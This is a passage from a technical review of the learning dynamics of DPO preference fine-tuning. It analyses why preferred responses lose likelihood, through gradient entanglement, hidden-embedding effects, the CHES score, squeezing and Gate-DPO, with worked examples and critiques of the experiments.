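$$(e_{y^+}-\pi)\cdot(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-})=1-\pi(y^+|x)+\pi(y^-|x),$$

which can't be negative.

Longer responses behave the same way. The pushes cancel on any opening tokens the two responses share, and the calculation above applies at the first token where they differ. After that token their contexts differ, so each remaining token of the preferred response gets only an upward push, as in SFT. The likelihood of the preferred response can therefore fall only if different contexts share parameters, as they do in a real language model, which uses the same weights in every context.

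### How one pair can lower its own preferred response

As before, let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. After one small step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)\approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\approx C\,\big(g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2\big),$$

with $C=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. These are the formulas of Jian and colleagues with the current probabilities divided out. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, had already derived them and called the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each log-probability depends on the gradient of the other.

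In the first formula, $\|g^+\|^2$ is the effect of pushing the preferred response up, and $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is the side effect of pushing the dispreferred one down. The preferred response's likelihood falls when $g^+\!\cdot g^->\|g^+\|^2$. The margin grows by $C\,\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves either way. The table gives some made-up cases, with changes in units of $C$.

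| Norm of $g^+$ | Norm of $g^-$ | Cosine | $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −3.6 | +4.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

Suppose the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses' log-probabilities have norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6. The preferred response's log-probability then changes at a rate of −0.2 and the dispreferred one's at −2.8, so the margin grows at 2.6. Swapping the norms makes both responses more likely. Yuan and colleagues use the same name for this second case, and they regard it as a hazard when the dispreferred responses are unsafe.

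The last row shows that similarity alone does not make the preferred response's likelihood fall. It falls exactly when the cosine between the two gradients exceeds $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$. Since a cosine is never above 1, the dispreferred response must have the longer gradient. If the two gradients are nearly identical, the likelihood of each response barely changes.

Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred response often had the larger gradient in their runs. This is plausible because SFT on the preferred responses makes their tokens more likely, which shrinks their gradients. Gradients also add up over tokens, so a long dispreferred response will tend to have a larger gradient than a short preferred one.

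The condition describes one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Actual training takes many steps on batches of pairs, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. The Qwen run of Jian and colleagues is some of the best evidence that the condition is still informative in practice.

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

In their 2024 paper *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues proposed one cause of the fall in the preferred response's likelihood. They considered pairs with a small edit distance, where changing only a few tokens turns one response into the other. For example, two solutions to an arithmetic problem might differ in only one digit.

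Suppose the two responses have the same length and differ at a single position. Before that position, the upward and downward pushes cancel. At that position, the preferred token gains probability. After it, DPO raises and lowers the same tokens in two nearly identical contexts. *Smaug* assumes that, compared with the context after the dispreferred token, the model in the context after the preferred token gives each of these later tokens at least as much probability and every alternative token at most as much. The upward push is then weaker than the downward one, because the model is already more confident in the preferred context, and the later tokens become less likely.

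Yuan and colleagues calculate the size of each change under the same assumption. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some later position, and the one in both responses has probability 0.9 in the preferred context and 0.6 in the dispreferred one. The gradients of its log-probability with respect to the logits are $(0.1,-0.1)$ and $(0.4,-0.4)$. Their inner product is 0.08, and the squared norm of the first is 0.02. If one set of logits served both contexts, the token's log-probability in the preferred response would change by 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. At the position where the responses differ, the preferred token's log-probability rises by 1 if the two alternatives started equally likely. So 17 later tokens like this one are enough to make the whole preferred response less likely.

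This argument depends heavily on the two contexts sharing their logits. If each context had its own logits, the later token would gain 0.02 instead of losing 0.06. A real model is somewhere in between, depending on how similarly it processes the two contexts.

To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response named the correct sentiment and the dispreferred response named the wrong one. In one version of the dataset, the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". Another version added "sentiment" to the end of both responses, and a third added "sentiment based on my judgement".

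The results all matched the argument's predictions. The preferred response became more likely only in the one-word version. Its likelihood fell in the other two, and fell further with the longer ending. The cosine between the gradients rose in the same order, from negative for the single words to its highest value for the longest ending. In a fourth version, with extra words on both sides, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words had a cosine close to 1.

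In the two versions with an added ending, however, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ did not exceed $\|g^+\|^2$. Under the condition, the likelihood of the preferred response should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the formulas are only first-order approximations. The experiment is good evidence that shared text makes the fall worse, but it does not confirm the threshold.

### One prompt and one token

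*Smaug* attributes the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to the text that comes after the point where the two responses differ. Razin and colleagues showed that the fall can happen without any such text. They used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with, and assigned each prompt a preferred and a dispreferred one-token answer. They trained three models on the preferred answers with one epoch of SFT, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt.

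The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. It also lists notable tokens that gained probability, ignoring variants that differ only in capital letters or a leading space.

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Before | After largest drop | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
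|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | No | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Yes | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes". When the two answers had similar meanings, as in this case, much of the probability went to answers with a different meaning, which is harmful. When they had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to harmless variations in how the preferred answer was spelled.

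These runs remove several proposed causes. The responses have no later tokens to share. There is only one training pair, so other pairs can't interfere, and a model with eight billion parameters has enough capacity to fit one example. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* had pointed to multiple examples and limited capacity. Neither is necessary for the fall, though either may make it worse.

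The fall doesn't require SFT either. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with base models that had not gone through SFT and found a similar fall. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested SFT as the cause. Their Reddit experiment is compatible with Razin and colleagues' result if SFT only makes the fall more likely in some settings. The fall also occurred with IPO, a related loss that drives the margin towards a fixed target.

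### How "No" over "Never" becomes "Yes"

The one-token result appears to conflict with the calculation for free logits and with a theorem of Yuan and colleagues that DPO must raise the likelihood of the preferred response in a one-token pair. The important difference is that their theorem assumes training changes only the model's last layer.

To compute next-token probabilities, a language model first turns the context into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. Training can change a logit by changing either vector.

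If $h$ stays fixed, every token's logit depends on its own unembedding and nothing else. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token then never becomes less likely. When $h$ can move too, their derivation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+|x)\;\propto\;\Big(W_{y^+}-\sum_{z}\pi(z|x)\,W_z\Big)\cdot\big(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big)+\big(1-\pi(y^+|x)+\pi(y^-|x)\big)\,\|h\|^2.$$

The last part comes from the change in the unembeddings. It equals the free-logit result multiplied by $\|h\|^2$, so it always raises the preferred token's likelihood. The part before it comes from the change in the hidden embedding and can be negative.

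DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, because that is the quickest way to separate the preferred token $y^+$ from the dispreferred token $y^-$. All tokens share the hidden embedding, so the move changes the logit of every token $z$ by an amount proportional to $W_z\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})$. If this amount is larger for $z$ than for $y^+$, $z$ becomes more likely relative to $y^+$.

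A toy example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can favor "Yes". Suppose that one coordinate of the unembeddings represents agreement, with values of 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never", and that "No" and "Never" differ in no other coordinate. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then one unit toward agreement. Moving the hidden embedding $h$ that way changes the logits by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by a wider margin, as intended, but the logit of "Yes" has risen by 4 relative to that of "No". The update to the unembeddings raises the logit of "No" by $\|h\|^2$, which isn't enough to offset this change if $\|h\|^2$ is below 4.

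When "Yes" is preferred to "No", training again moves the model towards agreement, but now the preferred token itself expresses agreement. The tokens that gain probability relative to it are mostly other ways of writing "Yes". The same mechanism therefore explains both the harmless and the harmful rows in the table.

The explanation relies on unembeddings encoding meaning as linear directions, which earlier work on word vectors supports. Razin and colleagues also found that $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ often has a relatively large component orthogonal to $W_{y^+}$, which means that much of the movement is often unrelated to the preferred token's direction.

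However, the likelihood of the preferred response does not always fall for one-token pairs. Whether it falls depends on where the tokens lie. In the GPT-2 experiment with "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred token became more likely and the other less likely.

### The CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every token come into play. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Write $h^+_k$ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_k$ for the same in the dispreferred response. Then

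$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big(\sum_k h^+_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k h^-_k\Big)-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2.$$

Each sum adds up the hidden embeddings of one whole response. The first term is large when the two responses put the model into similar states. The second term subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood.

This has the same form as $g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^+\|^2$, and for good reason. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the unembeddings is

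$$\sum_k(e_{y_k}-\pi_k)\,h_k^\top,$$

where $e_{y_k}-\pi_k$ is the model's prediction error at token $k$. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore a sum of products $h_k\cdot h_{k'}$, each multiplied by a coefficient for how similar the two prediction errors are. The coefficients lie between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found them to be mostly positive across the models and datasets they examined, so they replaced every one with 1. What remains needs no gradients at all, and one forward pass over the dataset is enough to score every pair.

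The simplification discards some relevant information. A token that the model predicts with near certainty has almost no prediction error, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but it counts in the CHES score as much as any other token. The score also leaves out the unembedding effect that turned "No" into "Yes".

Even so, the CHES score predicted the fall very well. For each of several models and datasets, Razin and colleagues ranked the preference pairs by score and took five groups of 512, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They ran DPO on each group separately and measured the change in the average log-probability of its preferred responses. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores had larger falls for every model. Preferred responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Results were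 similar on AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO.

They compared this with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, which the *Smaug* explanation suggests, divided by length to make pairs comparable. The other was the inner product between the final hidden embeddings of the two responses. Neither measure reliably identified the pairs that make preferred responses less likely. In nearly all of the groups chosen with these measures, the preferred responses became more likely, and the few falls were small.

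*Smaug* showed a fall in controlled settings where the responses really are almost identical. Ordinary preference pairs rarely are, so the failure of edit distance doesn't refute the paper. The condition on the gradients suggests another reason for that failure. Two nearly identical responses usually have gradients of nearly the same length, and in that case the preferred response's likelihood can hardly fall. The CHES score is likewise zero when the two sums are equal, and it becomes large when the dispreferred response's sum points the same way as the preferred one's and is longer.

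That raises the question of how much of the score is really about similarity. Hidden embeddings tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the text. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same unit vector, the score becomes

$$|y^+|\,\big(|y^-|-|y^+|\big),$$

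where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. A preferred response of 100 tokens paired with a dispreferred one of 150 would score 5,000, and swapping them would give −7,500, with no difference in similarity. Razin and colleagues noticed the pattern in real pairs. In those with high scores the dispreferred response is often longer, and in those with low scores the preferred one is.

Length might therefore explain part of the score's success on UltraFeedback. They ran three comparisons, but none ranked by difference in length, which would have been informative. However, they also define a version of the score that divides by the lengths, and they used it to filter a dataset of refusals to unsafe prompts, so the case for similarity doesn't depend on length alone.

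### What the theory leaves out

Razin and colleagues derived all this using the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden embedding of each context as a free parameter that training can move independently of the others. This is a big improvement on treating the logits as free parameters, since contexts interact through the unembeddings and tokens through the hidden embedding. But in a transformer, the hidden embeddings are outputs of the network, so changing the weights to move one also moves the others, especially those of similar contexts.

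The *Smaug* argument is about a model that computes nearly the same logits for two nearly identical contexts, and the simplification removes this kind of sharing. It also makes the relative sizes of the terms unreliable. In the toy example, "Yes" gains on "No" only if $\|h\|^2$ is small enough, but that threshold assumes that the hidden embedding and the unembeddings learn at the same rate. In a real network, the hidden embedding changes because a very large number of weights change, and it need not change at the same rate as the unembeddings.

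The theory also describes only the direction of change at each instant. It does not track the hidden embeddings through training, although they determine the next change. It predicts which single tokens gain probability but is little help in predicting which longer responses do, because that depends on coefficients whose signs are hard to guess. The score can therefore identify pairs whose preferred response is likely to lose probability, but it can't predict whether that probability will go to a paraphrase or to something worse.

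### Interference between different pairs

So far the only source of trouble has been the pair's own dispreferred response. But all the pairs in a dataset train the same weights. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the preferred response of pair $i$ changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+|x_i)\approx\frac{\eta\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma(-\beta m_j)\;g_i^+\!\cdot\big(g_j^+-g_j^-\big).$$

Only one of the $N$ terms comes from the pair itself. Suppose a batch has 64 equally weighted pairs, and pair $i$ contributes +0.5 to its own preferred response while each of the other 63 contributes −0.01. The total is −0.13, so the likelihood of the preferred response falls even though the pair easily satisfies the condition for a rise.

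Razin and colleagues work out when training on one pair lowers the likelihood of another pair's preferred response, in the case of one-token responses. This can happen when the pairs contradict each other, so that the answer preferred for one prompt is dispreferred for the other. It can also happen without a contradiction. Suppose "Yes" is preferred for one prompt, and "Sure" is preferred to "Nope" for another. If the model already gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Nope" on the first prompt, training on the second will usually lower the probability of "Yes" on the first. This is because the hidden embeddings of different prompts mostly point in similar directions, so training the model towards "Sure" on one prompt also moves it towards "Sure" on the other.

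Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this kind of interference with single training steps. They first proved that a DPO step raises a response's probability whenever the response wins more of its comparisons in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict. A preferred response that never loses should therefore always become more likely. However, the formula behind the theorem includes only a response's effect on itself, much as if each response had its own logit.

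With a dataset of one pair, the results agreed with the theorem. The preferred response became more likely, the dispreferred one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed, although a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Since this happened after a single step, it can't be due to damage that builds up over a long run, and was instead caused by the presence of other pairs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* describes a toy problem that fits this pattern, in which preferred responses became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many.

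Kim and colleagues attribute the fall partly to correlations in meaning between responses. In the one-pair experiment, the similar response became more likely, which shows that training on one response can spill over to another. The experiment doesn't show that these spillovers cause the fall, because they would do so only if the harmful ones outweighed the helpful ones.

Interference could also explain the awkward detail in the GPT-2 experiment. "Positive sentiment" is the preferred response for a cheerful tweet and the dispreferred response for a gloomy one, so training on one kind of pair counteracts training on the other. A pair could meet the condition for a rise, and its preferred response could still become less likely because of the other pairs in the batch. But the one-word version has the same conflict, and the likelihood of its preferred responses rose, so interference can't be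 the whole explanation.

Like the condition on the gradients, the CHES score is computed from one pair at a time, so it doesn't account for how pairs affect each other. The percentile test grouped pairs with similar scores. A steep fall in the top group could come from each pair lowering the likelihood of its own preferred response, or from 512 pairs with long dispreferred responses lowering the likelihood of each other's preferred responses. Training on one high-scoring pair at a time would distinguish these explanations.

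## The view that pushing down unlikely responses feeds the most likely one

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ran DPO on small models and tracked the likelihood of both responses in each pair, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. Nearly all of these became less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, some other output must have become more likely. They argue that the gains go to whichever output was already most likely, and call this the squeezing effect.

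### What one downward push does

Consider a single position with next-token probabilities $\pi$, and suppose that training only lowers the log-probability of one token, $y^-$. The gradient of that log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_{y^-}-\pi$, so a step of size $s$ in the opposite direction changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_{y^-}=-s\,(1-\pi_{y^-}),\qquad \Delta z_i=s\,\pi_i\quad\text{for every other token } i.$$

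Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token becomes less likely relative to the top token if its logit rises by less. The table shows one step of size 5 on the dispreferred token alone.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | +3.5 | 0.972 |
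| Second | 0.20 | +1.0 | 0.023 |
| Preferred | 0.08 | +0.4 | 0.005 |
| Dispreferred | 0.02 | −4.9 | 0.000006 |

The dispreferred token had a probability of only 0.02, but the top token gained 0.27. Most of that came from the second token and the preferred one, though the update wasn't meant to suppress either. A step of 5 is very large for real training, but many small steps with the same total would move slightly more probability to the top token, because its logit rises faster as its probability grows.

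For a very small step, token $i$ gains probability exactly when

$$\pi_i>\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_{y^-}.$$

The threshold in the example is 0.52, so only the top token gains probability. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely token other than $y^-$ gains at any step size. Whether the other tokens gain depends on the two quantities on the right.

The sum of squares is large when the distribution is peaked. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred tokens keep their probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. If two other tokens share the remaining 0.90 equally, the same step lowers the preferred token's probability to 0.014. If one of those two has 0.88, the preferred token's probability drops to 0.0017.

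The second quantity is the probability of the dispreferred token. If training instead pushes down the token with probability 0.70, the threshold is negative and every other token becomes more likely. The token at 0.08 then rises to 0.14.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the same contrast with a simple 50-class classifier. When all classes started at about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. When they pushed down the top class of a peaked distribution, its probability went to the few next most likely classes and the rest barely changed. When they pushed down a class that started at about 0.00001, the top class gained much more probability and all the others fell, including those that had been fairly likely.

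A downward push also doesn't fade as the token becomes unlikely. In SFT, $e_y-\pi$ shrinks towards zero as the target token becomes likely. When training pushes a token down, its logit keeps falling at nearly the full rate $s$ even as its probability approaches zero, and the logit of the most likely remaining token rises faster as that token gains probability. In DPO, only the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ slows this down, and it depends on the margin $m$, which starts at zero however unlikely the dispreferred response is.

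### What carries over to DPO

The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred token. If both tokens follow the same context, the two $\pi$ terms cancel, and the step changes only two logits, adding 5 to the preferred token's and subtracting 5 from the rejected token's. With the starting probabilities in the table, the preferred token rises from 0.08 to 0.93 and the top token falls from 0.70 to 0.055. Ren and Sutherland concede this cancellation in an appendix. They say squeezing still dominates when the two contexts are dissimilar, but leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

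Any squeezing in DPO must therefore come from the positions after the responses diverge. Each later token of the dispreferred response has a context that the preferred response doesn't share, so no upward push cancels the $\pi$ term there, and the most likely token in that context gains probability. This changes how the model would continue the dispreferred response, but it can affect the preferred response only if the change spreads to other contexts.

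The main formula of Ren and Sutherland describes this spread. After a training step in context $c'$, the log-probabilities in another context $c$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\,|\,c)\approx-\eta\,A(c)\,K(c,c')\,G(c').$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in $c'$. The matrix $K$ determines how strongly a change to the logits in $c'$ affects those in $c$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The analysis assumes that the relative sizes of $K$ for different examples stay fairly stable during training. The paper checks this assumption directly on a network that classifies handwritten digits, but uses only indirect measures for language models, where calculating $K$ requires too much computation.

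A rough calculation shows how much the pushes must spread between contexts for this explanation to work. Suppose $K$ transfers the full push from one context to another, and every context has the probabilities in the table. The upward push on the preferred token raises its log-probability at a rate of 1.38. A downward push on a different, dispreferred token elsewhere lowers the preferred token's log-probability at a rate of 0.44. Four such downward pushes are enough to outweigh the upward one. Upward pushes on the rest of the preferred response can compensate if those tokens are also unlikely. But if SFT has already made them the model's top choice, pushing them up also favours the top token.

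This calculation assumes that the same token is the most likely one at every position. In ordinary text the most likely token changes from one position to the next, so the effect will usually be much weaker. Razin and colleagues found, however, that the corresponding coefficients in their analysis were mostly positive on real data. Squeezing would produce that pattern, but so would words that appear in both responses.

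The squeezing explanation, like the one based on similar responses, therefore relies on shared parameters. It also predicts that the lost probability goes to the model's most likely output, and that the damage is worst when the dispreferred response was already unlikely.

### Off-policy pairs and longer SFT

The second prediction would explain why DPO often works better with on-policy pairs. A model samples its responses from regions where it assigns high probability, so pushing one down resembles pushing down the 0.70 token. Off-policy responses, written by a person or another model, are more likely to contain tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. Ren and Sutherland call a low-probability region a "valley".

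Yan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics fit this account poorly, because the preferred responses became less likely only when both the preferred and rejected responses were on-policy or nearly so. The declines were small, but squeezing predicts larger declines when the responses are further off-policy.

SFT can also make squeezing worse. Training on the preferred responses makes the model's predictions more peaked and, with enough epochs, lowers the probability of the dispreferred responses. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, with the same learning rate in both stages. The log-probabilities of the responses they tracked fell faster after ten epochs than after one. This agrees with Rafailov and colleagues' Reddit experiment, in which the preferred responses became less likely when SFT came first.

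However, longer SFT also shrinks $\|g^+\|$, which makes a fall more likely even without squeezing, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Where the probability went

For their main experiments, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 training examples from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They then tracked responses to 500 of the training prompts.

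The dispreferred response fell in likelihood faster than its own rephrasings, which fell faster than rephrasings of the preferred response. The preferred response fell more slowly than its rephrasings because it was the only one of these that DPO pushed up directly. If pushing a response up or down also moves similar text in the same direction, that effect alone predicts this order, but Ren and Sutherland doubt that it is strong enough to make almost everything fall so quickly.

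To find where the missing probability went, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position in each preferred response, whether or not it was the token in the response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90.

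This is the best direct evidence for squeezing in a language model, because the top tokens gained probability while the preferred response lost it. But the top tokens at successive positions need not form a sentence, and the model might never write them in that order, because each one is predicted from the preferred response's text, not from the earlier top tokens. The sum also rises whenever predictions become more confident, whatever the cause, and it rose during SFT, which doesn't push down particular responses.

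Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may also explain why models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase after long DPO training. As the model becomes more confident in its top choices, sampling is less likely to break out of a loop. They did not test this link separately.

### SFT on both responses

If unlikely dispreferred responses cause the damage, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both responses of each pair and then ran DPO as usual. This teaches the model the dispreferred answers before DPO discourages them, but they are often reasonable answers, and DPO can push them down efficiently from a higher starting point.

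They compared this "extended" SFT with ordinary SFT on Qwen1.5-1.8B, using 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH and two epochs of SFT. Both models then went through the same DPO training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each judged the two models' answers to about 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons the extended model won.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
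| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extended model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, so its advantage doesn't come simply from a better starting model. The size of the advantage is less certain. The judges disagree by up to 14 percentage points, and with about 1,000 comparisons, a 51.5% win rate can't be distinguished from a tie. Ren and Sutherland also left degenerate answers out of the comparisons, even though squeezing should make them more common.

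The log-probabilities changed as predicted. With extended SFT, those of the other responses fell more slowly during DPO, and those of the top tokens rose more slowly after an initial drop. But extended SFT also trained the model on twice as many responses, which confounds the comparison. A control with the same amount of extra text from another source would show whether the dispreferred responses themselves matter.

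### Reducing the push on unlikely responses

Later work attributes squeezing to how training applies the downward push. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes it to "improperly applied gradient ascent" and extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses whose loss is already small but whose gradient is still too large.

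Gate-DPO, the method introduced in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weakens the push on such responses directly. It first computes a number $s$ for how likely the dispreferred response's tokens are under the current model. In the sequence-level version, $s$ is their geometric mean probability. A gate $g$ then scales the dispreferred log-ratio in the loss:

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-g\,r^-\,]\big),$$

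where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two log-ratios. The software treats $g$ as a constant when it computes gradients. With the default settings of $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.10$, the gate is 0.92 when $s$ is 0.15, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.10, and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. A token-level version instead sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with $\tau=0.005$, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

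The gate also shrinks the margin inside the loss, so the weight on the pair declines more slowly. Suppose the dispreferred response's log-probability has fallen by 23, the preferred response's hasn't changed, and $\beta=0.1$. The weight is then 0.009 under DPO and 0.024 with a gate of 0.5, so the gate makes the upward push on the preferred response more than twice as strong.

The main experiments used Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The table shows the average change in log-probability during preference training. The unrelated responses include answers to other prompts and scrambled text.

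| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |
| Extended SFT, then token-level Gate-DPO | +1.15 | −7.04 | −1.96 |

Under ordinary DPO, the log-probability of the model's top output rose by 5.85 while those of all the responses in the table fell, as expected from the squeezing effect. Both gates reversed the decline for the preferred responses and almost eliminated it for the unrelated ones. However, the margin grew by only 8.5 to 8.9 with the gates, compared with 14.5 under ordinary DPO.

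The exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, because an appendix gives the preferred responses' change under DPO as −4.84 instead of −11.90, although the training budget is described as the same. The gated runs in the appendix gained 3.50 and 3.93, so the direction of the result is the same.

The gate's success shows that the downward push caused the harm, but not that it did so by squeezing. Multiplying the dispreferred log-ratio by $g$ also multiplies $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ in the formula for the preferred response's change, so the gate would also help if the problem were that the two responses are too similar. The longer-lasting upward push could account for some of the gain.

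It is also unclear how much the gate's targeting of unlikely responses matters. The token-level gate averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7 over training and worked about as well as the sequence-level gate, which can nearly switch off the push. A control that multiplied every pair's dispreferred log-ratio by 0.65 would show whether targeting matters. DPO-Shift, the closest comparison, scales that log-ratio by the same factor for all pairs. Its preferred responses still lost 10.60, though a different factor might have done better.

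Evidence that the gate improves answers is thin. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, favoured the gated model in all 32 comparisons of models and losses, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%, but every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so the results are far from independent. Both DPO and Gate-DPO often produced repetitive text at this scale. One DPO answer stood out for repeating "flat" more than 50 times in a description of the sea.

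### Why the results on extended SFT differ

Ren and Sutherland present extended SFT as an effective remedy, while *Gradient-Gated DPO* concludes that it does not resolve the problem. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. In both papers, unrelated responses fell more slowly after extended SFT. Ren and Sutherland judged the remedy mainly by the quality of the final answers, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* did not measure for extended SFT. The failure it reports is that preferred responses fell by 12.20 with extended SFT, compared with 11.90 without it.

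One possible explanation is that the likelihoods of the preferred and unrelated responses fell for different reasons. Extended SFT makes the dispreferred response more likely, which should reduce squeezing and so protect unrelated text. But it does not make the model treat the two responses in a pair as less similar. If the interaction between their gradients lowers the preferred response's likelihood, that likelihood can keep falling after squeezing has weakened. The figures in the table fit this explanation, but they come from one small model.

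The experiments also differ in model size and data. Ren and Sutherland tested the remedy on a model more than four times larger and tracked responses to prompts from the training set, where DPO pushes the preferred responses up directly, while *Gradient-Gated DPO* used held-out data. Its figures for extended SFT are also inconsistent. It reports a margin of 8.86, but the changes it reports for the two responses imply 11.06.

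The results for larger models in *Gradient-Gated DPO* also leave unclear how squeezing depends on size. On Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 6.24 on Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B. DPO hardly changed the LLaMA model. The log-probability of dispreferred responses fell by just 0.88, so the margin grew by only 0.82, which at $\beta=0.1$ lowers the loss on a typical pair from 0.693 to about 0.65. There was little downward push to cause squeezing, so the result does not establish that LLaMA-7B is immune to it.

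## The view that the fall follows from the objective itself

The explanations so far depend on how gradient descent changes a network that uses the same weights for every context. Two other arguments concern only the loss and the objective behind it. One is that preferred responses should become less likely on average if SFT has succeeded. The other is that the DPO loss does not determine how likely they should be. If either argument showed that a fall is unavoidable, changing the network or optimiser could not prevent it.

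### An average that cannot rise

Rafailov and colleagues start from an identity. Sample responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big).$$

This is the definition of the KL divergence with the sign reversed. (The KL divergence in the RLHF objective runs in the opposite direction, averaging over the trained model's samples.) A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio is zero at the start of training and negative once the model's probabilities change. For example, if two responses go from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25, their log-ratios are +0.41 and −0.69, and the average is −0.14.

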